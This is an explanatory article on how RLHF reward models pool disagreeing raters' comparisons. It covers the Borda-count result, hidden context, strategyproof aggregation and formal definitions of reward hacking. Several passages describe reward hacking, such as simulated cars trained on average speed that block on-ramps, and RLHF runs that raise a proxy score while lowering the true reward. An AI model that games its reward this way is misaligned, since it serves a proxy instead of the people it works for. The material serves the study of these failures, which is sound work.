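# Rater disagreement and hidden context as a set of true rewards for judging reward hacking

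## How reward models are trained from many raters, and what it means to hack one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare responses and choose the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to give responses that the second model predicts people would choose. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it alongside instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

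Training of this kind can lead to reward hacking, where the score rises while the quality it was meant to measure gets worse. To show that this has happened, we need a true reward, which is a function that measures how good the model really is. The formal literature usually assumes that there is exactly one true reward, but raters often disagree, and then it is unclear whose standard it should reflect.

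### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual reference for the whole procedure is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters. They first wrote example answers, which a pretrained model learned to imitate. The resulting model is the reference policy, the starting point for the later steps. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, it is the probability π(y | x) of giving response y to prompt x.

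The second step produces the reward model. Raters ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs, so that nine responses yield 36 comparisons. To get from comparisons to scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

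When two responses have equal rewards, each is equally likely to win a comparison. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-scoring response wins about 73 percent of the time, and if they differ by 2, about 88 percent. Adding ten points to every response changes none of these odds, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The zero point is therefore a convention, and InstructGPT's developers shifted the scale so that the raters' own example answers scored 0 on average.

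The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over all comparisons, where y_w is the response that won and y_l the one that lost. There is no term in this formula for the rater. Each comparison enters as a prompt, a winner and a loser, and a thousand comparisons from one person weigh as much as one comparison each from a thousand people. The outcome is a pooled reward, one function fitted to everybody's choices at once.

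A few raters can produce most of the data. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers found at one point that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80 percent of it. They largely let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The interface also recorded how strongly a rater preferred one response, but the researchers used this only to drop the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

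In the third step, developers train the language model against the reward model. They look for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term is a penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy π_ref, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving. The penalty was already part of an early language-model version of the method, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). It is there because the reward model has learned mostly from responses that the reference policy tends to write. Far from those its scores are extrapolations, some of them much too high, and an unrestrained search for high scores will tend to end up exactly there.

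Developers have since varied the method considerably. Direct preference optimization, for instance, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Some current work still uses one. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe from September, includes a stage of reinforcement learning against a Bradley–Terry reward model, which was taken from an open release instead of being trained on newly collected human labels. *Rufus-Air* warns that such scores are unbounded and noisy, and that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

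### Two definitions of hacking

The pooled reward is a proxy, meaning a function that training optimizes in place of the true reward. Researchers compare policies under either function by their expected return, written J. In a task with many steps, J is the expected sum of the rewards, with later rewards usually discounted. For a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, J_R(π) is the average of R(x, y) over prompts x and the responses y that π produces. Any reward function R therefore ranks all policies from worst to best.

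Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built the first formal definition on these rankings. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of rewards is hackable if some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 but is worth 2.

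Very few pairs pass this test once policies may randomize, as language models do when they sample their responses. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all such policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Finite sets of policies are more forgiving: for any reward function there is another that ranks the policies differently and is still unhackable with respect to it. (A later paper, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), found that this second result needs one more condition, which excludes sets of policies whose behavior varies along a single line.)

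The definition is arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It is symmetric, so it makes no difference which function is the proxy. A policy with a terrible proxy score and excellent real results therefore counts as evidence of hackability, even though training on the proxy would be unlikely to find it. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Hackability also means only that some change of policy would do damage, not that training will make that change.

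Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition closer to what people mean when they complain of hacking. They saw two gaps to fill. A function that simply reverses the true reward will produce awful results when optimized, but nobody would call this hacking, since the function was never a sensible proxy. There also has to be some level of true reward below which the outcome counts as hacked and above which it is merely mediocre. The reference policy, which they call the base policy, settles both matters. A function is a proxy for R if the two have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π optimized for that proxy ends up with

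J_R(π) < J_R(π_ref).

One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars travel among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. When they trained the autonomous cars on average speed alone, the cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely but left the cars on the ramps at a standstill. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the reference policy to −57,380.

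Laidlaw and colleagues also ran a language-model version. RLHF without any penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, which is hacking by their definition, while RLHF with the usual KL penalty raised it slightly, to 16.81. A second, larger reward model stood in for the true reward, which is a common and reasonable way to study how a small reward model breaks down. But both reward models were single functions of prompt and response, so the result could not have shown a conflict between raters, whatever the policy did. They left out the comparison run that would have trained directly on the larger model because they found that enough optimization could hack it too.

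The two definitions can give different results for the same training run. Suppose the true reward rises, then falls, but finishes above its starting level. The fall makes the pair of rewards hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition there is no hacking, because the final policy still beats the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a more demanding baseline. It calls a proxy misspecified if the best policy for the proxy falls short of the best policy for the true reward.

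All of these definitions take the true reward as given. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) relax this somewhat in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They consider every function that has a given correlation with the proxy under the reference policy, and train a policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these functions gives it the lowest reward. These functions form a set of candidate true rewards, but the researchers assume that one of them is correct and that the designer doesn't know which. Disagreement among raters may produce a different kind of set, in which every member correctly describes what somebody wants.

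### Hidden context

Raters often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the InstructGPT raters, whom OpenAI selected with a screening test, agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes these disagreements with a single formal model. The utility of a response a is u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, meaning anything that affects the judgment but is not an input to the reward model. Each comparison has its own z, drawn from some population. Given z, the rater picks the response with the higher utility, or either one with equal chance in a tie. The probability that a beats b in the data is therefore the share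 of the population for which u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), plus half the share for which they are equal.

This differs from the Bradley–Terry model in where the randomness comes from. In that model, all raters report unreliably on one reward r. If a response wins 73 percent of its comparisons against another, the fitted gap is about 1, whether each rater wavers or 73 percent of raters always choose that response and 27 percent always choose the other.

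Hidden context has four main sources.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a case where the raters have different needs. A chatbot advises American high school students on college admissions, and its developers ask users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of the users come from high-income families and would rather read something else. Income is not an input to the reward model, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users gain a little, but the students who needed the information to see how they could afford college lose a great deal.

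The same rater can prefer different answers depending on the criterion. The core of Anthropic's dataset in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* combines 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness with 42,000 for harmlessness. A detailed answer to a dangerous request may win on helpfulness and lose on harmlessness, and once the two sets are mixed, the criterion behind each comparison is hidden context. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters who judged the two qualities separately agreed 69.00 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety, compared with 61.65 percent when they used a single scale. Some of the disagreement between raters therefore comes from combining criteria, though most of it remained after the split.

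A rater's judgment may depend on facts that the reward model isn't given, such as the date. In an example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered Jacob Zuma and the other Cyril Ramaphosa, and the rater preferred the second answer. In 2017, a well-informed rater would have chosen the first.

Raters make momentary errors when they misread, get tired or click the wrong button. Siththaranjan and colleagues represent these errors by giving the rater a stable utility μ(a) for each response a and adding fresh random noise z to it at every comparison.

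Standard training reduces all four to one score per response, implicitly using a voting rule called the Borda count. Knowing this doesn't settle what training should compute. Both definitions of hacking require a true reward R, and if u(·, z) changes with z, it is not obvious which function R should be. The sources of hidden context even suggest different candidates, since a slip of the finger isn't part of anyone's considered standard, while a student's need for financial aid is plainly part of hers.

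The true reward could be a single reward that all the raters are trying to report, with their differences being reporting errors. It could also be the average of u(a, z) over the population, in which case a large loss to a few can outweigh a small gain to many. Or each rater's own reward could be a true reward, in which case a policy can hack the pooled reward with respect to some raters while serving others well.

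## What a reward model learns when raters disagree

Training on pooled ratings gives each response a single score, even when raters disagree. With only two responses, the gap between their scores can match the win rate exactly. With three or more, there may be no set of scores that matches every win rate, and the ranking then depends on how the fitting procedure distributes the errors.

In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, three groups of raters attach these utilities to responses a, b and c:

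| Share of raters | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

Response a wins 60 percent of its comparisons with b and 60 percent of those with c, while b wins 90 percent against c. No Bradley–Terry scores fit all three rates. Fitting the rates for a against b and b against c would put a about 2.6 points above c, so a should beat c 93 percent of the time, not 60. Minimizing the usual loss gives scores of roughly 1.03 for a, 1.17 for b and 0 for c. This ranks b first, although a wins most of their direct comparisons and is worth more than twice as much on average.

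### Why the ranking is a Borda count

The rule behind this result is the Borda count. In an election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter places below it. For a set A of responses, the equivalent is the average chance of winning a comparison:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) · Σ_c P(a preferred to c),

where the sum runs over all responses and a response's comparison with itself counts as one half. In the example, the Borda counts are 0.57 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.33 for c.

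Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit produces this ranking, given unlimited data, pairs sampled uniformly from all the responses, and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score. If û is the fitted reward, then û(a) > û(b) exactly when BC(a) > BC(b).

The idea of the proof is fairly simple. At the minimum of the loss, no small change to any one score can improve the fit. Setting the derivative with respect to û(a) to zero gives

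Σ_c σ(û(a) − û(c)) = Σ_c P(a preferred to c).

The right side is the total of a's actual win rates, which is its Borda count times the number of responses. The left side is the total that the fitted model predicts. The fit therefore matches each response's total, but not necessarily its individual win rates. In the example, it predicts that a beats b 46 percent of the time and c 74 percent of the time, when both rates are 60 percent, and the two errors cancel. The left side is the same increasing function of û(a) for every response, so a response with a larger total must have a higher score.

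The theorem covers the order of the scores, not the distances between them. The distances matter when developers train a policy with a KL penalty, because the penalty can outweigh a small advantage in score. Without the penalty, maximizing the score selects the response with the highest Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the result on simulated data. Each response was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility was that number. From 0.8 upward, its utility was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, so the average utility was still the number. The fitted scores followed the Borda count rather than the average utility. A response at 0.79 has a Borda count of about 0.89, while one at 0.9 has a count of only 0.5, because half the time its utility is zero and it loses to almost every other response.

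The two rankings agree in some cases, for instance when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. Developers could also use the same win rates to rank responses by a rule other than the Borda count. The Copeland rule scores each response by the number of rivals it beats by a majority minus the number that beat it, and it would rank response a first in the example above. Developers get the Borda count because they fit a Bradley–Terry model, whether or not they would have chosen that voting rule.

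### How much a strong preference counts

Siththaranjan and colleagues derived an identity that makes the difference from average utility clearer:

BC(a) = E_z[F_z(u(a, z))], whereas average utility is E_z[u(a, z)].

Here F_z(t), the cumulative distribution function of rater z's utilities, is the share of all responses whose utility to z is below t, with ties counting half. The Borda count converts each rater's utility into a position between 0 and 1 before averaging. A rater's favorite response scores close to 1 whether she slightly prefers it or badly needs it. If her utilities are roughly normally distributed, F_z is S-shaped, so differences in utility still show up among middling responses but shrink among responses with very high or very low utility.

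The college-admissions chatbot shows what this can cost. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose that the 80 percent of users from high-income families each lose 1 when the chatbot brings up the Pell Grant, and that the other 20 percent each gain 10. The average gain from mentioning the grant is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2,

yet four in five comparisons go against it. Its Borda count is 0.35, against 0.65 for leaving it out, and the fitted reward for mentioning it is 1.39 points lower. If the low-income students gained 1,000 instead of 10, the average would rise to 199.2, but the comparisons and the fitted scores would be exactly the same.

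Suppose also that the reference policy mentions the grant half the time and the trained policy never does. High-income users gain 0.5 each, low-income users lose 5 each, and average utility falls by 0.6. If average utility is the true reward, the trained policy is worse than the reference policy on this question, which is the kind of loss Laidlaw and colleagues use to define hacking. If the true reward is what most users want, the trained policy is better.

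Flattening out strong preferences can be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it could be quite dangerous to cater to whichever group has the most extreme preferences. The Borda count limits such a group's influence on the result, but it also limits the influence of students who need financial aid.

These calculations assume that raters always choose the response they prefer. If raters sometimes choose the response they like less, their choices reveal something about how strong their preferences are, because someone who hardly cares chooses almost at random while someone who cares a lot chooses consistently. If each user followed a Bradley–Terry model with the utilities above, high-income users would choose the grant response 27 percent of the time and low-income users would choose it almost always. The grant response would then win 42 percent of all comparisons instead of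 20 percent, but it would still lose the majority.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use a similar case to show that there is no limit to the harm. Suppose 70 percent of users gain 1 from a response and 30 percent lose M. Even if users' choices are partly random, the response wins about 51 percent of comparisons when M is 100, and the average utility is −29.3. Making M larger barely changes the win rate, because the users who lose M already reject the response every time.

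Aouad and colleagues also worked out how the pooled fit weights different users when there are many responses. They describe each response by a vector of features and each user by a vector β, which gives the value that the user places on each feature. They assume that the feature difference X between two compared responses follows a Gaussian distribution centered on zero. The vector that the pooled fit recovers is then proportional to

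E_β[w(β) · β], where w(β) = E_X[σ′(X·β)].

Average utility would instead use E_β[β], which weights all users equally. The derivative σ′(t) equals σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), the variance of a yes-or-no choice with probability σ(t) of "yes". It is largest, at 0.25, when the user is equally likely to choose either response, and it approaches zero as the choice becomes certain. The fit therefore weights each user by the variance of their choices, so users with the strongest preferences get the smallest weights.

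The formula follows from the same condition as the Borda theorem. At the best fit, the average of σ(X·β̂)X equals the average of σ(X·β)X over all users. For Gaussian X with covariance matrix Σ, Stein's lemma turns the average of σ(X·β)X into Σβ · E[σ′(X·β)]. The matrix Σ appears on both sides and cancels, leaving the weighted average.

Users with extremely strong preferences still influence the fit, so Aouad and colleagues go too far in concluding that it ignores them. The weight w(β) shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the preference strength β, so the product of w(β) and β levels off instead of vanishing. Suppose one user's typical utility gap between two responses is 1, and a second user has the same tastes at ten times the intensity. The second user gets about a fifth of the first user's weight and therefore has nearly twice the influence on the result, compared with ten times under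 average utility.

### How the choice of comparisons changes the ranking

A response's Borda count depends on which responses it is compared with. The theorem above assumes that every response is equally likely to be the alternative, which real datasets don't guarantee. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) generalized the theorem to responses drawn from any distribution D. The pooled fit then ranks each response by its chance of being preferred to another response drawn from D. They proved this for direct preference optimization and noted that similar reasoning applies to RLHF with a separate reward model.

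If all raters shared one reward, D would make no difference to the order, since a better response has a higher chance of winning against every opponent. When raters disagree, a response can do well against some opponents and badly against others. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of rater, each following a Bradley–Terry model:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
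|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average and narrowly beats response 1, winning 50.2 percent of their comparisons. But response 1 beats response 3 more often than response 2 does, 57.5 percent of the time compared with 52.0 percent, so it benefits more as response 3 appears more often. When response 3 makes up 2 percent of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, response 2 ranks first, but at 4 percent response 1 does. This change occurs even with infinitely many comparisons, so collecting more data would not prevent it.

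The ranking also depends on how noisy the raters' choices are. When all three responses are equally common, response 1 ranks first. If the raters become noisier, so that it takes twice the utility gap to produce the same odds, response 2 ranks first, even though the average utilities are unchanged.

This could easily happen, since the responses that raters compare usually come from the developers' own models. A developer who generates these responses with a different model may get a different ranking of a given set of responses, even though the raters' preferences have not changed.

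Another of Shirali and colleagues' examples concerns the length of summaries and has three equally common types of rater. All three value a medium summary at 1. The first type values a long summary at 4 and a short one at 0, the second values short at 4 and long at 0, and the third values both at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1. Medium summaries still have the highest Borda count, even though only the third type likes them best, and by only 1 point.

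If the raters follow a Bradley–Terry model, medium summaries win only about 50.3 percent of their comparisons with each of the others. The resulting gap in fitted reward is about 0.01, so a policy trained with a substantial KL penalty would hardly favor them. But if the raters always chose the summary they preferred, medium summaries would win two out of three comparisons.

Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys to test whether such reversals occur with real opinions. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers grouped the respondents by political leaning and estimated each group's reward for each answer from how often the group chose it. They then calculated how the answers would have fared in pairwise comparisons.

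With uniform sampling, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, though every group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. It was the top choice of Republicans and the second choice of people with no stated leaning. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability from some answers to others changed which answer had the highest Borda count.

Shirali and colleagues picked this question because it shows the problem well, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Their wider analysis covered 1,519 questions from 19 surveys. For 306 of them, or 20 percent, some change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top answer. In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23 percent of the sampling probability was enough. The researchers searched for changes that would have these effects, and an arbitrary change in sampling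 would alter fewer rankings.

The Borda ranking agreed with the average on most of the surveys' questions. Shirali and colleagues suggest this is because the political groups often gave similar answers. Grouping people only by politics hides any disagreement within each group, so the analysis may understate how often the rankings differ. The result is still some evidence that pooling does little damage on questions where people mostly agree.

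### Why raters can gain by misreporting

A rater who knows how the Borda count works can help her favorite response by voting against its closest rival, even when she likes the rival. In the example with responses a, b and c, 60 percent of raters like a best and prefer b to c. If they vote honestly, their votes for b over c help b finish ahead of a. If slightly more than a sixth of these raters chose c over b instead, a would come first, and the utility of everyone in the group would rise from 3 to 10.

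This takes just over 10 percent of all raters. In a large and evenly balanced pool, that many people would have to coordinate. But when about 20 people supply most of the comparisons, as they once did for Anthropic's dataset, three of them could be enough. Raters may not actually do this. A contractor who will never use the model has little reason to, but an activist who wants a chatbot to take her side has plenty.

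Misreporting raises average utility in this example because a is the better response on average. In other cases it can do a lot of harm, and replacing the Borda count with another rule doesn't necessarily prevent it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that keep each rater's comparisons separate, estimate a reward for each rater and then combine the estimates. The paper calls a method strategyproof if no rater can expect a better outcome by misreporting, whatever the other raters do.

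One method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, maximizes a cautious estimate of average reward. Suppose responses have two features, and rater 1 values only the first while rater 2 values only the second. Response a has 0.5 units of each feature, and response b has 0.75 units of the first and none of the second. If both raters are honest, a wins with a total reward of 1 against 0.75, and each rater gets 0.5.

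Now suppose that rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first. The reported total for a drops to 0.5, so b wins. Rater 1 now gets 0.75 and rater 2 gets nothing. A similar lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that tries to maximize the reward of the worst-off rater, because rater 1 can make herself appear to be the worst-off.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a single strategic rater can bring the average reward under Pessimistic Social Welfare close to zero, even when there is a response nearly everyone would like. In their example, the rater claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody values, including herself, because the only response with much of that feature also has a little of something she does value.

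Full protection against misreporting can greatly reduce the average reward across raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method, even a randomized one, achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, or about 1/40 for a pool the size of InstructGPT's. The proof treats responses as candidates in an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under that theorem, when three or more candidates can win, the only strategyproof rule without randomness is a dictatorship, which always picks one particular voter's favorite. That favorite may be worthless to the other k − 1 raters, while some other response is worth nearly as much to the dictator and a great deal to everyone else.

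To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues add the assumption that the policy can adjust each feature of its responses independently. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each rater's comparisons, which gives a maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) of how much the rater values each feature. It then takes the median estimate for each feature across raters and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic values consistent with the data.

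Raters gain nothing by exaggerating when their preferences are aggregated by the median. If the median rater wants more of a feature, the policy supplies as much as possible. A rater who also wants more already gets it. A rater who wants less is already on the other side of the median, so claiming to hate the feature ten times as much doesn't move the median.

Because the method estimates preferences from noisy choices, it is only approximately strategyproof. With k raters, d features and n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), if her comparisons cover the features well. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n). By this bound, the method needs many raters and, because the second term grows with k, a great many comparisons from each.

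This bound relies on the median being close to the mean, which holds for symmetric populations but can fail badly for lopsided ones. In the college example, the median user loses 1 from hearing about the grant, but users gain 1.2 on average. Adding more users of the same kinds never closes this gap, so the median method would leave out the grant, as the pooled fit does.

More recent work studies which ways of combining preferences are strategyproof, rather than how to estimate them. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved that two kinds of rule are strategyproof when utilities are linear in a fixed set of features. The first holds a separate vote on each choice the model will face, counting only which option each person prefers. The second is a random dictatorship, which picks one person at random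 and follows her preferences.

Both rules ignore how strongly people feel, so no one has a reason to exaggerate. In the college example, a majority vote would again leave out the grant. A random dictatorship would include it with 20 percent probability, for an expected average gain of 0.24, compared with 1.2 from always including it.

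## One true reward, with disagreement as error

Methods that estimate a separate reward for each rater assume that each rater has one. A simpler view is that all the raters are trying to report a single true reward, and they disagree because some of them get it wrong.

There are good reasons to hold this view. Rating is repetitive, and raters inevitably make some careless mistakes. Many prompts also have a right answer, and a rater who prefers a wrong one has usually made a mistake rather than expressed a taste. If her mistakes counted as a true reward, a chatbot that learned to answer correctly would be hacking the pooled reward and lowering hers.

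Modest agreement between raters is also consistent with this view. If each rater independently picks the better response with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The InstructGPT raters agreed 72.6 percent of the time, which is what this formula gives if they all wanted the same thing and each chose correctly about 84 percent of the time. A majority of five such raters would be right about 97 percent of the time. A reward model can get a similar benefit without five votes on every pair, because it fits one function to many similar comparisons and independent errors tend to cancel.

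### When errors cancel

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a theorem that makes this argument precise. Let ū(a) be the average utility of response a over the hidden context, and let

ε(a) = u(a, z) − ū(a)

be the amount by which a particular judgment departs from that average. The theorem assumes that these departures are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. It also assumes that the difference between two departures is equally likely to be positive or negative and sometimes falls arbitrarily close to zero. Under these conditions, the pooled reward û ranks responses exactly as average utility does:

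û(a) > û(b) exactly when ū(a) > ū(b).

Response a beats response c whenever ε(c) − ε(a) is smaller than the gap ū(a) − ū(c). Since the departures ε have the same distribution for every response, the chance that a beats c depends only on this gap and never falls as the gap grows. A response with a higher average therefore does at least as well against every opponent, and it beats any response with a lower average more than half the time, so it has the higher Borda count.

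Normally or uniformly distributed errors satisfy the conditions, even when the errors are large. The conditions are plausible for misclicks and lapses of attention, which can happen whatever the responses contain. They are also plausible when the responses are about equally easy to judge.

It doesn't cover the college-admissions chatbot. With the numbers used earlier, mentioning the Pell Grant is worth 1.2 on average, and the departures from that average are −2.2 for high-income users and +8.8 for low-income users. Leaving the grant out is worth 0 to everyone, so its departures are all 0 and the two distributions differ.

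Honest mistakes can also violate the conditions if some responses are harder to judge than others. Suppose a long technical answer is worth 2, and raters' estimates of it have a standard deviation of 3. Two short answers are worth 1.5 and 0, and estimates of each have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are normally distributed, the technical answer beats the better short answer 57 percent of the time. But it beats the worse short answer only 74 percent of the time, while the better short answer does so 98 percent of the time. The Borda counts are 0.60 for the technical answer and 0.64 for the better short one, so the pooled reward ranks them in the wrong order. Collecting more comparisons would not fix the ranking, even though there is only one true reward and every rater is trying to report it.

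Errors that most raters share don't cancel either. If people generally overrate confident-sounding answers, the average ū includes that error, and the theorem guarantees only that pooling recovers the order in which ū ranks the answers.

### Whether an answer expresses a preference

Some raters' answers may not express a preference at all. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on some sixty years of research on surveys and decision-making to argue that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine raters' preferences.

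In a 1964 study of public opinion, Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Other people care about the subject but form their preference on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind, so the wording of a question can change their answer. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 percent survival rate than when told it has a 10 percent mortality rate.

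Raters may also interpret the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each may apply her reading consistently, so asking her again would not expose the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this, like confusion about the task, as a fault in the instructions.

Some answers express genuine preferences. These answers tend to stay the same over time and when the question is reworded, fit with the person's related attitudes, and predict what she chooses.

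Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences on the spot, and rewrite instructions that people read differently. They would count only genuine preferences as evidence that people want different things. This is a good objection to treating every rater's answers as a true reward, but it is also a problem for the single-reward view, because misleading wording can push many raters in the same direction.

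Ghafouri and colleagues tested their argument on two datasets. PRISM contains scores that about 1,500 people from 75 countries gave to chatbot responses. The researchers looked for near-identical prompts where the same person had scored the responses, and called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They report that 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent) were inconsistent, but in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55 percent) were.

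Neither number measures reliability well, because the researchers matched the pairs by prompt alone, and a person can score different responses differently without contradicting herself. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same response as well as the same prompt.

In 44 of the inconsistent pairs, the prompt, the response and the model were identical. One person rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion or inattention, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

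The researchers based these classifications partly on their own view of whether anyone could have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. They also looked only at inconsistent cases, so we can't work out from their results what share of repeated ratings were stable.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, has 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that three of them made the same request in different words:

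| Request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Raters whose two ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The app and reactor questions produced large differences about equally often, but pooling ratings would affect those differences very differently. On the app question, raters moved in both directions, and the averages were only about 1 point apart. Errors should behave this way if the single-reward view is right. On the reactor question, the average fell by 15 points, and adding more raters of the same kind would not remove that shift. With only three pairs, and one researcher deciding which prompts were equivalent, these results illustrate the two possibilities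 but do not estimate how common each one is.

### What happens without the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Since few raters in PluriHarms had judged the same thing twice, they measured inconsistency indirectly. They had three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme, they then calculated

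inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance in a random set of her scores of the same size.

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across themes. Most raters had an average ratio below 1, so their ratings had some structure. The half of raters with lower ratios rated harm 13.19 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments make the rater pool too permissive.

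Another possible explanation is that some raters distinguish more than others between prompts on the same theme. Someone who considers anything to do with self-harm dangerous will give similar scores throughout that theme. Someone who thinks a question about warning signs is harmless but a request for methods is dangerous will give scores that vary widely. The second rater gets the higher inconsistency ratio and, if most of the questions are innocent, the lower average harm rating. If she is nevertheless reliable, as she may be, filtering would remove people who judge prompts by their details and keep those who judge by topic.

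The headline figure of 13 points is the gap between the two halves, though Ghafouri and colleagues describe it as the shift that filtering causes. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by about 6.6 points.

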